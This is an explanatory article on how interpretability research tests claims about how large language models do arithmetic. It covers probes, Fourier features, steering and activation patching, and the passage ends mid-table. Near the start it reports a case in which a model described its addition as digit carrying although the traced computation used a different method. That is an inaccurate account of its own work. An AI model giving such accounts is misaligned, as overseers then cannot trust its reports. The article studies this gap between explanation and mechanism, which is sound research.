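# Evidence for How Large Language Models Do Arithmetic: Telling a Mechanism from a Correlation

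## How a language model answers an addition problem, and what is claimed about it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Nobody programs it to add, yet a good one completes "36 + 59 =" with "95". Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain such abilities by recording and altering the numbers a network computes as it runs. Addition is well suited to this research. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues point out in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) that every intermediate quantity in an arithmetic problem has a name (operand digits, carries, column sums), so a researcher knows in advance what to look for and what its correct value is.

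A language model's explanation of how it added two numbers may not match its computation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they had asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models, how it had got 95. The model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the researchers' trace of the computation showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum while another, in parallel, worked out its last digit. The model had learned to write the explanation people usually write, even though it adds in a different way. Evidence about the method therefore has to come from the activations, the values that parts of the network take on a given input. Most disputes about arithmetic in language models are about how much such evidence proves.

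### From "36 + 59 =" to "95"

The network first splits the prompt into tokens, the words and word pieces of its vocabulary. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, use prompts of four tokens, which here would be "36", "+", "59" and "=". The network then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 4,096 entries in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three openly available models on which much of this research rests. From that point each position in the prompt has a running vector of this length, the residual stream, and the layers of the network (28 in GPT-J, 32 in the other two) add to it in turn. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the update at position *i* and layer *l* as

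$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where *h* is the residual stream, *a* is the contribution of attention and *m* is the contribution of the feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention moves information between positions. It only looks backwards, so the position of "36" never receives anything about 59, while the position of "=" can draw on the whole problem. The MLP works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes a single number *s* from the incoming vector, then writes back a fixed vector *v* of its own, scaled by that number:

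$$m = \sum_n s_n v_n$$

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at "=" with every token in its vocabulary and gives each token a score, called a logit. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities. Contributions to a logit add up, so many weak ones can determine the answer together. Suppose that some neurons add 2 to the logit of every answer from 88 to 97, and that others add 2 to the logit of every answer ending in 5. Only 95 receives both. Because probability is proportional to the exponential of the logit, 95 is about 7.4 times (*e*²) as likely as any answer that receives only one, other things being equal.

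Researchers agree fairly well on where in the model the addition happens. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) swapped activations between prompts in GPT-J. They found that the answer was sensitive to the first MLP at the operand tokens and, at the last token, to attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. They interpret this to mean that attention carries the operands to the end of the prompt, where the MLPs produce the result.

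Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested a similar account by restricting how information moves between tokens in Llama 3 8B. For roughly the first half of the layers, they kept every token from receiving information about the specific numbers elsewhere in the prompt. They then let the last token attend to the others for only two layers. The model still solved 99.5% of the three-number sums it had solved before, and 85.4% of the two-number sums, such as 36 + 59. An unrestricted model could compute the sum at the position of "59", since attention gives that position access to "36 +". The experiment shows that the model can mostly manage without such computation, but not that the unrestricted model never does it.

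Many studies record activations at "=" because the model predicts the answer from that position. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues could accurately read out the answer only there, and only from layer 16 onwards.

A model can give the answer in one prediction if the answer is a single token. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J has single tokens for the numbers up to 361, Pythia-6.9B up to 557 and Llama 3.1 8B up to 999. They therefore draw both operands from 0 to 99, which gives 10,000 problems with sums no larger than 198. Other models, such as Gemma 2 9B, split numbers into digits. To answer 95, such a model must write the 9 first, and that 9 already depends on the carry from 6 + 9. The calculation is then spread over two predictions, so a recording at "=" may capture only part of it.

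These choices narrow what the studies cover. Kumar and colleagues required answers that are single tokens in all three of their models, so they kept all 10,000 additions but only 3,023 of the 10,000 multiplications on the same operands. Many researchers also exclude the problems that the model gets wrong. For GPT-J this removes a substantial share, which varies with the set-up. The model solved 80.5% of the additions in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test and 55.9% in Mamidanna and colleagues' test, which used almost the same range of operands. Differences between the prompts probably explain the gap.

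### Numbers on a line and on circles

A vector can represent a number in many ways. The simplest is as a position along one direction in the vector space, with 59 farther along than 36, and 95 farther than 59. This preserves size but is poorly suited to representing last digits, because 36 and 96 end in the same digit yet lie far apart.

A number *n* can be placed on a circle at the angle 360° × *n*/*T*, where *T* is a chosen period. Its coordinates are then cos(2π*n*/*T*) and sin(2π*n*/*T*). Numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by *T* land on the same point. When *T* is 10, the remainder is the last digit, so 36 lands on the same point as 6, 16 and 96. A pair of directions that holds the cosine and sine for some period is called a Fourier feature.

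| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | remainder 0, at 0° | remainder 1, at 72° | remainder 6, at 216° |
| 59 | remainder 1, at 180° | remainder 4, at 288° | remainder 9, at 324° |
| 95 | remainder 1, at 180° | remainder 0, at 0° | remainder 5, at 180° |

In every column, the angles of 36 and 59 add up to the angle of 95 once full turns are subtracted. At period 10, for example, 216° + 324° = 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the angle of 95. This follows from the arithmetic of remainders, whether or not any network uses it.

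At period 2 the circle shrinks to two opposite points, one for even numbers and one for odd. Periods 2 and 5 together determine the last digit (95 is odd and divisible by 5, so it ends in 5). The circle at period 10 therefore adds no information, though it may still be a more convenient form. The numbers 15, 85 and 95 fall at the same point on each of the three circles, so to distinguish them a network needs a longer period, such as 100, or the line.

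Kantamneni and Tegmark found repeating patterns in how GPT-J represents numbers. They ran the model on the numbers from 0 to 360 and analysed the residual stream after the first layer, much as one analyses a sound for its pitches. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. For numbers below 100, they also found a direction along which the representation changed almost linearly with the number's size. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes such periods as natural for arithmetic in base 10, but warns that representing numbers well differs from following the rule of addition.

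### Features and superposition

Interpretability researchers use the term "feature" when a property of the input, such as a number being even, ending in 6 or lying near 60, corresponds to a direction in the activations, a group of directions or a single neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives examples from an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, where one neuron in layer 21 tracks the last digit of the sum and another in layer 28 tracks the tens digit.

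However, a property may not correspond neatly to one neuron, because the model may have too few dimensions to give each property its own. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model that handles all of written language plausibly has to keep track of more properties than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that training very small networks can produce superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap.

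Consider three features in a plane, with directions 120° apart. When only the first is active, at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5. If the next step turns negative values into zero, it recovers all three features perfectly. When the first two are both active at strength 1, each reads 0.5, so the right features appear but at half their strength. Overlap therefore causes little error as long as few features are active at once, a condition that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, also stresses. *Toy Models of Superposition* itself left open how far these lessons carry over to large networks.

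In arithmetic, a direction that seems to represent "the sum ends in 5" may therefore represent other things as well. Kumar and colleagues compared the directions for about fifty quantities in each of two tasks, addition and multiplication. Between 78% and 91% of the pairs of directions were closer together than expected by chance, partly because many of these quantities are functions of the same digits.

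### Five questions about a claim

Suppose a researcher finds a pattern in the activations at "=" that varies with the last digit of the sum. The finding becomes more useful as more of the following questions are answered.

1. Can the quantity be decoded? The claim is that a probe, a small model that learns to predict a quantity from activations, recovers the 5 of 95, and does so on problems outside its training set.
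2. Does the output depend on it? To find out, researchers erase or replace the part of the activation that holds the 5 and look at what happens to the answer.
3. Does it play the part of a variable in a stated algorithm? Here the prediction has to be specific. School addition computes a last digit (5) and a carry (1), and then the tens digit, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. If someone transplants the last digit from a run on 42 + 11 = 53, the model should answer 93. If they transplant the carry, which is 0 in that problem, it should answer 85.
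4. Is that algorithm the only one that fits the evidence? The method that the Transformer Circuits Thread describes combines a rough size, near 92, with an exact last digit. With 3 as the new last digit it also leads to 93, so the first transplant cannot tell it from school addition. The second might, since the rough-size method has no separate carry to transplant.
5. Does the account hold beyond the prompts tested? What is true of "36 + 59 =" may fail for "thirty-six plus fifty-nine", for numbers that take several tokens, or for a sum hidden in a table of dates.

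The levels run from the least to the most ambitious claim, but the question of scope applies to all of them, since a probe can also fail on a new wording. Kumar and colleagues, who use a similar division, show that a result can meet one level without meeting the others. They test whether a quantity is decodable, what geometric shape its values form, whether the shape belongs to that quantity or to a related one, and whether the output depends on it. Before any adjustment of the activations, 89% of their 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity passed the first test. Of the 1,330 cases that went through the whole procedure, counted over three ways of preparing the activations, 46 passed all four. They consider this count conservative because each stage has its own threshold, but the thresholds probably don't explain all of the gap between the two results.

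A correlation is a match between an activation and a quantity across many prompts. Such matches are easy to find because the two operands determine everything else in an addition problem. If the vector at "=" holds 36 along one direction and 59 along another, a probe can recover 95 by adding the two readings itself, even if the network never added them. A mechanism is an account of how the network produces the answer. It identifies the parts of the network that compute the quantity from 36 and 59 and the later parts that use it to raise the logit of 95, and it correctly predicts which answer the network will give when someone changes the quantity midway. An activation can match the quantity on every prompt without affecting the answer, in which case changing the activation leaves the answer the same.

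### The main accounts and the models behind them

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a line with circles at several periods, and add by rotating it. Nikankin and colleagues argue that models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the operands and make answers that fit it more likely. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that separate groups of MLP neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of the result.

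These accounts may be compatible. A neuron that raises every answer ending in 5 would count as a heuristic, could belong to the group for the units digit, and might take its input from a circle with period 10. Researchers also do not always agree on whether their dispute is about facts or about the word "algorithm". *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem. Both sides of the dispute between helix and heuristics examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so differences between networks cannot be its main source.

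Most of the detailed work is on open models of this size, about 6 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because the experiments require access to every activation. But Stolfo and colleagues included a model of 2.8 billion parameters, and Baeumel and colleagues one of 70 billion. Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrate on GPT-J because its MLPs have a simpler form, which makes single neurons easier to interpret, and they leave most of their results on Llama 3.1 8B to an appendix. They therefore examine individual components most closely in a model that gets about 80% of additions right, while Llama gets 98% right.

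## What it shows when a number can be read from the activations

To build a probe, researchers run a model on many prompts, record the activation at the same place in the model each time, and label each recording with the quantity they are looking for. They then fit a simple formula, separate from the model, that predicts the label from the activation, and test it on prompts they held back. This procedure doesn't test whether the model itself uses the quantity.

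Probes differ in the shape they assume. A linear probe predicts a number from the activation *x* as

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$$

where training sets the direction *w* and the constant *b*. This suits a quantity that lies along a line. To choose among categories, such as the ten digits, a logistic probe computes one such score per category and picks the highest. A circular probe takes readings along two directions, treats them as the sine and cosine of an angle, and converts the angle into a digit:

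$$\hat{y} = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\mathrm{atan2}(w_1 \cdot x,\; w_2 \cdot x)$$

A sinusoidal probe combines many waves. In the version that Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) propose in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, every candidate number *n* from 0 to 999 receives the score

$$\text{score}(n) = \sum_k (w_k \cdot x)\, A_k \sin(f_k n + \varphi_k)$$

and the probe picks the candidate with the highest score. Training sets the directions as well as the height, frequency and shift of each wave. Some researchers also use an MLP probe, a small neural network that can combine its readings in ways the simpler probes cannot.

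### Reading a sum that the network has not computed

A linear probe can do the addition itself when the network has only stored the two operands along different directions. If the activation at "=" is *x* = *a*·*u* + *b*·*v*, where *a* and *b* are the operands and *u* and *v* are perpendicular unit vectors, a probe with weights *w* = *u* + *v* outputs exactly *a* + *b*, even on problems outside its training set.

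Probing for a carry can mislead in the same way. If the activations encode the two units digits linearly, a linear probe can add them and check whether the sum exceeds 9.5. For 6 and 9 the sum is 15, so the probe correctly reports a carry, whether or not the network computed one.

The last digit of the sum is a harder test. Suppose the activation consists of one part that depends only on *a* and another that depends only on *b*, however each part represents its operand. Take four problems: 36 + 59 = 95, 31 + 54 = 85, 36 + 54 = 90 and 31 + 59 = 90. A logistic probe that gets all four right must score "5" above "0" on the first two and below it on the last two. Each operand contributes a fixed amount to the difference between the two scores, and both pairs of problems contain the same operands, so the differences add up to the same total in each pair. That total would have to be positive for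 the first pair and negative for the second, so the probe gets at least one of the four wrong. All 10,000 problems with operands from 0 to 99 fall into groups of four like this, so the probe's accuracy is at most 75%. If a logistic probe did better than that over the whole set, the network must have combined the operands nonlinearly, though its answer might not depend on the result.

### Control tasks

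A probe can also succeed by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. Such a probe might just memorize each word's usual tag. To measure how much a probe can memorize, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used the same tag for that word in every sentence. The probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

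A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Although the two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, the MLP's result is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. When Hewitt and Liang cut the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 points and its accuracy on the real tags hardly changed.

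*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still presents selectivity as evidence that a representation encodes a property, though two earlier papers question the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is quite unlike the linguistic task because its best solution is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags despite ranking as highly selective in other tests. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels. That assumption is doubtful, since an activation that identifies a word also determines the word's random tag.

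For arithmetic, the more serious limit is that the random-label control does not detect the problem in the example of the two lines. In that example, a linear probe reads *a* + *b* perfectly and fails on random labels for the pairs (*a*, *b*), so it is highly selective even though the network has not added the two numbers. A better control would be a quantity that is as easy to compute from the operands as the sum but useless for the task, such as *a* + 2*b*. If a probe recovers 154 from "36 + 59 =" as accurately as it recovers 95, its success with 95 is no evidence that the network computed the sum.

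*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this principle in a different setting. Its probes predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning will help a model when transplanted. Activations from earlier positions in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the control shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes still outperform this control.

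### What probes have recovered

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, tested whether the values of whole numbers can be read linearly from a model's activations. They gave 9,000 addition problems with operands of 2 to 10 digits to two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B, and trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each operand. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, but fewer than half fell within 1% of the true number. Because the operands range from 10 to almost 10 billion, even a probe that recovered only the number of digits would show a strong correlation. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions did largely follow the number of digits.

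They controlled well for length by training probes to predict a third number, drawn at random for each problem with as many digits as the operands. Knowing the length helps as much in predicting this number as in predicting the operands, but the probes for the operands always did better. The activations therefore carry information about value beyond length, though linear probes could not extract it precisely enough for exact addition.

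Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, suspected that models represent digits separately. When they asked Llama 3 8B to add several numbers, about 80% of its errors affected a single digit of the answer, and often not the last one. If the model were making a noisy estimate of the total, its answers would more often be off by 1 or 2. They trained one circular probe per digit on numbers up to 2,000, holding out 200 for testing, and repeated this for different number bases. In base 10, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers.

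Comparing base 10 with other bases works as a control, but some bases are harder tests than others. In base 2, a number near 2,000 has eleven digits, and the probes must get all of them right. Bases 9 and 11 are fairer comparisons because numbers near 2,000 have four digits there, as in base 10. For Llama, the probes' accuracy was 7% in base 9 and 8% in base 11. The same kind of probe fails on digits that the model does not need to track, so the probes' success in base 10 reflects how the model represents numbers.

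Štefánik and colleagues moved from bare numbers to ordinary text about times, medicine, cooking and arithmetic. Across six models, the sinusoidal probes exceeded 90% accuracy in most cases on numbers they had not been trained on, with exceptions mainly in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on the artificial prompts did poorly on ordinary text. A probe that is highly accurate on "36 + 59 =" may therefore have learned something specific to that format.

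These probes mainly recover numbers already in the prompt. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) looked for the result instead. They gave Gemma 2 2B additions of three-digit numbers and recorded the residual stream at "=". Because this model writes one digit at a time, the probes predicted only the hundreds digit. They chose 800 problems so that the model got about half wrong. In the last layers, circular, logistic and MLP probes recovered the digit the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy, and probes with the same designs recovered the correct digit with over 90% accuracy.

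Since the two digits differ in about half of the problems, a single reading cannot explain both results. The activations contain information about the correct answer even when the model writes a wrong one. By comparing the two readings, or by training a classifier directly, Sun and colleagues could predict with over 90% accuracy whether the model would make an error, compared with 50% for guessing. Without further training, these error detectors still reached over 80% accuracy on intermediate steps of word problems.

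The probes for the correct digit might have been doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, where MLP probes recovered each digit of the operands with 88% to 100% accuracy. The probes for the sum were still inaccurate there and became accurate only in much deeper layers. Sun and colleagues argue that if access to the operands were enough, the sum should have been readable at layer 5 too. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry. But later layers might put the operands into a form that is easier to add, or 560 training problems might have been too few for a probe to learn addition from the earlier form. Sun and colleagues conclude only that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result.

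### Fourier spikes without readable digits

Fourier analysis reveals repeating patterns directly, so it seems to avoid the need to train probes. Kantamneni and Tegmark's spectrum of GPT-J, for example, has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. However, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that a peak at period 10 does not imply that a model separates numbers by their last digit.

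They examined embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens before the first layer, for the numbers from 0 to 999. Writing *e*(*n*) for the embedding of *n* and *N* for the number of embeddings, they compute

$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} e(n)\, \exp(-2\pi i \nu n)$$

The squared length of this vector, its power, is large when the embeddings contain a pattern that repeats every 1/*ν* numbers. Fu and colleagues found spikes in power at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they tested, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other designs, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that assign vectors to words. The spikes also appeared when they used no model and replaced each embedding with a count of how often the number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

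A theorem by Fu and colleagues explains why a spike can mislead. Suppose *T* is a period that divides *N*, and the numbers are sorted into *T* groups by their remainder when divided by *T*. Let Φ be the total power at period *T* and its harmonics, the shorter periods *T*/2, *T*/3 and so on. Fu and colleagues prove that Φ/*N* equals the variance of the group averages.

- If Φ is zero, no linear probe can identify the remainder better than chance.
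- For any amount of power, however large, there are embeddings with at least that much on which the best linear probe is only marginally better than chance.

A spike is thus necessary for a logistic probe to read the remainder, but not sufficient. If Φ is zero, the groups have the same average, and a logistic probe fitted to all the numbers has no difference to use. A cut placed by hand could still beat chance in contrived cases. For example, if three even numbers are at −1, −1 and 2 and three odd numbers are all at 0, both averages are 0, but a cut at −0.5 sorts five of the six correctly.

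To prove the second part, Fu and colleagues construct embeddings that are single numbers. They write *n* = *r* + *mT*, where *r* is the remainder and *m* counts the complete periods below *n*, and set

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm$$

For *n* = 95 and *T* = 10, *r* is 5 and *m* is 9. *A* controls the distance between groups, and *B* controls the spread within each group. Changing *B* moves all the group averages by the same amount, so the spike at period *T* stays the same size.

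They illustrate this with *A* = 5. When *B* is 0.03, the numbers ending in 5 lie between 25 and 28 and those ending in 6 start at 30, so a probe can separate all ten groups with nine cuts. When *B* is 31, the numbers ending in 5 run from 25 to 3,094 and every other group covers nearly the same range. The probe's accuracy falls to about 11%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The proof uses an even larger *B*, above 45 in this example, which puts the numbers on the line in their natural order. A linear probe can divide a line into at most ten stretches, and a long stretch of consecutive numbers contains every last digit about equally often.

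This also happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, on the same 10 billion tokens. They scored linear probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. At period 10 the transformer scored 85, or about 86.5% of last digits correct. The LSTM stayed at chance for every period they tested, although its power at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. In the LSTM, the periodic pattern lay along directions in which numbers with the same last digit also differed widely, so the groups overlapped. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised the LSTM's score to 39.

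The training text also affects the probes' accuracy, which varied when Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer on altered versions of the text. The spikes remained after every alteration.

| Training text | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| Cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most one number in view at a time | 45.0 |
| Cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Number sequences exchanged between texts | 28.8 |
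| Each number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | chance |

The last row is the most informative. How often numbers occur is enough to produce the spikes, but a model learns to separate last digits by using the words and other numbers that appear nearby.

Training on addition alone can also produce separable digits, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens. Transformers trained to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, learned to group numbers nearly perfectly by their remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. These models must compute a remainder modulo 1,000 to produce each token of the answer. Transformers trained only on numbers that fit in a single token did not need to compute this remainder, and probes of their activations stayed near chance.

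Large pretrained models pass the stricter test. Fu and colleagues report nearly perfect probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. So the last digit of 36 is probably readable in the models that arithmetic researchers study, but the evidence comes from the probes rather than the spectrum. Since these probes examine the embedding of one number at a time, they cannot show how a model adds two numbers.

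### When the model's answer does not follow the probe

A number can be readable at a position where it has no effect on the answer. In LLaMA-2-7B, Zhu and colleagues could read an operand's value at any token after it. But when they replaced Mistral-7B's activations at the ordinary words of the prompt, the model's answers hardly changed. Only the activations at the number tokens and the last token mattered. If the two models behave alike here, most of the copies a probe can find don't affect the answer.

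In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Linear probes on the activations at the end of the question identified the larger number with 93.5% to 98.9% accuracy, but the models' own answers were right 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For Llama-2-7B, the probe was right 98.4% of the time and the model's answers 50.8%.

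A linear probe could make the comparison itself, so the gap does not establish that these models made it and then failed to report it. One number is larger than another when the difference between their logarithms is positive, and the probe can compute that difference if the activation encodes both logarithms linearly. Yuchi and colleagues also trained probes to estimate the difference directly. For four of the seven models, the classifiers were clearly better than these estimates when the two numbers were close, which the researchers take as a sign that those models do make the comparison. This result is suggestive, but training a classifier only to tell larger from smaller may focus it on close cases more than training a probe to estimate differences does.

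Part of the gap also comes from how the models respond to the prompt. The researchers included one solved example when they asked for an answer, but not when they trained the probes. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, apparently because they were superficially imitating the example. Further training on the task (fine-tuning) raised the seven models' average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%. Adding the probe's error to the training objective raised it to 94.8%, although Llama 3.1 8B got slightly worse. This suggests that better representations help a model answer, but Yuchi and colleagues note that they never altered the representations while a model was answering.

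Several researchers have made such alterations, usually by steering, which means moving an activation along the direction a probe has found. Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral-7B towards larger results while it answered four-digit additions. When they steered the best range of layers, the answer increased in 73% of cases, far above their baseline. Any larger number counted as a success, so the test shows that steering influences the size of the answer, but not that it can produce a chosen value.

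Levy and Geva used a stricter test. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit of the number to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the 7, for example, should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, while a similar edit along a linear probe's direction succeeded in less than 1%. The circles therefore have some influence on the answer, but much less than 91% reading accuracy might suggest. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also hold the number in other forms, or may have already passed it on before the layer they edited.

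A poor choice of direction can also make steering fail. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied the birth years of 8,000 people in Llama-2-7B, for which earlier work had found a direction that affects the output. They fitted one linear probe by ordinary least squares, which minimizes only the prediction error, and others by ridge regression, which also penalizes large weights. To test a direction, they took the model's activation for one person, replaced its reading along that direction with the reading for another person, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to the second person's.

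| Direction | Error in reading the year | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Trained directly on the results of swaps | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The probe that read the year best had no effect when Emneby and colleagues steered with it, since 13.7 is also the error without any intervention. Their explanation starts from the weight that a probe gives to each principal component of the activations (one of a set of uncorrelated directions that together account for all the variation):

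$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here cov is the covariance between the component and the birth year, *σ*² is the component's variance, *n* is the number of prompts and *λ* is the strength of the penalty, which is zero for ordinary least squares. A component unrelated to birth year still has a small covariance with it by chance. With 8,000 prompts and a target scaled to a variance of 1, such a component typically gets a weight of about 0.011 if its standard deviation is 1, but about 1.1 if it is 0.01. Least squares therefore puts much of its weight on components that barely vary and the model does not use. The penalty keeps the denominator from becoming tiny.

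Some of these probes are much less accurate on fresh data. When a fifth of the people were held out, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's barely changed. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence task, the least-squares probe was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out data, even though steering with it had almost no effect.

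Ridge regression is still not a reliable way to find what a model uses. Emneby and colleagues tried the swaps with different penalties and kept the one that worked best, but the error fell by only about half. Their best penalty for Llama-2-7B was 10,000, while Zhu and colleagues used 0.1 for their number probes. The penalties are not directly comparable because the models, layers and targets differ, but Zhu and colleagues might have found a stronger effect with a larger one. When steering along a probe's direction fails, the model may still use the number along a direction the probe missed.

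## What patching and ablation establish, and how they mislead

To find out which parts of a network an answer depends on, researchers replace activations more often than they steer them. In an ablation, the replacement carries no information about the specific problem. Zero ablation sets every entry to 0, and mean ablation uses the average activation over many prompts. In activation patching, the replacement comes from a second prompt. A researcher might run the model on "42 + 11 =", store the output of the MLP in layer 20, then run the model on "36 + 59 =" and insert the stored output at the same place. If the answer moves from 95 towards 53, it depends on something in that MLP's output.

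Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here are additions, so a component that responds to additions in general has about the same activation on both, and swapping that activation changes little. Mean ablation has a similar limitation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that it deletes the information that varies across the averaged prompts and keeps what they share.

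### Direct and indirect effects

A component can affect a logit both directly and through later layers. For example, the MLP in layer 20 adds a vector to the residual stream, and that vector contributes directly to the logit of 95. It also changes the input to every later layer, and those layers may raise or lower the logit. To isolate the direct effect, a researcher patches the MLP but holds all later components at their outputs from the original run. Suppose patching lowers the logit by 3 when later components are free to change and by 2 when they are frozen. The direct effect is then a drop of 2, and the remaining drop of 1 is an indirect effect through later layers.

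Path patching can test the connection between any pair of components. It changes the earlier component's output only in the input to the later one, so it could show, for example, that an attention head in layer 13 affects the answer through the MLP in layer 20. The number of complete paths through a network grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them all is often impractical.

"Indirect effect" has another meaning in causal mediation analysis, the statistical framework that Stolfo and colleagues use. There it means the part of the prompt's influence on the answer that passes through a given component by any route, including the component's own contribution to the logits.

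### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers can patch between two prompts in either direction. In noising, they run the model on the original prompt and insert an activation from the other prompt. If the model no longer gives the original answer, the patched component was necessary for it. In denoising, they run the model on the other prompt and insert an activation from the original. If the original answer returns, the component was sufficient to restore it.

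Noising and denoising can identify different components of the same circuit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a circuit that recognises the words "Nobel Peace". An attention head passes on information about "Nobel", and a neuron combines it with "Peace". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, because disrupting any one of them breaks the circuit. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring it restores everything that depends on it, while restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" missing.

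The outcome of patching or ablation also depends on how components combine. One hypothetical model needs two components to produce the answer 95, one that signals "near 92" and one that signals "ends in 5". In another, two components both signal "ends in 5", and the later layers need only one of them.

| | Noising one component | Denoising one component |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | the answer breaks | the answer does not return |
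| The model needs either one | the answer survives | the last digit returns |

Someone who used only noising would miss both components in the model with a spare copy, and someone who used only denoising would miss both in the model that needs two signals. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, also links the direction of patching to the difference between necessity and sufficiency.

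### The first patching study of arithmetic

Stolfo and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to apply mechanistic interpretability to mathematical reasoning in transformer language models. They asked questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", using numbers from 1 to 300 and six wordings for each of the four basic operations, and put two solved examples before each question. For every wording and operation, they sampled 50 pairs of questions that differed in their operands. They patched the output of each MLP and attention module at each position, one at a time, and measured how the probabilities of the pair's two answers changed.

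Stolfo and colleagues used this method to trace the route described earlier, from the operand tokens through attention to the MLPs at the last token. But a late MLP could affect the answer either because it passes on the operands or because it adds the result. To tell these apart, they also paired questions with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a component between such questions should still disturb the model if the component carries operands, but not if it carries only the result.

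They then calculated what share of the MLPs' total effect came from those in the second half of the network at the last token, taking logarithms so that a few huge effects would not dominate.

| Model | Share when the results differ | Share when the results are equal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
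| Goat (LLaMA trained further on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |

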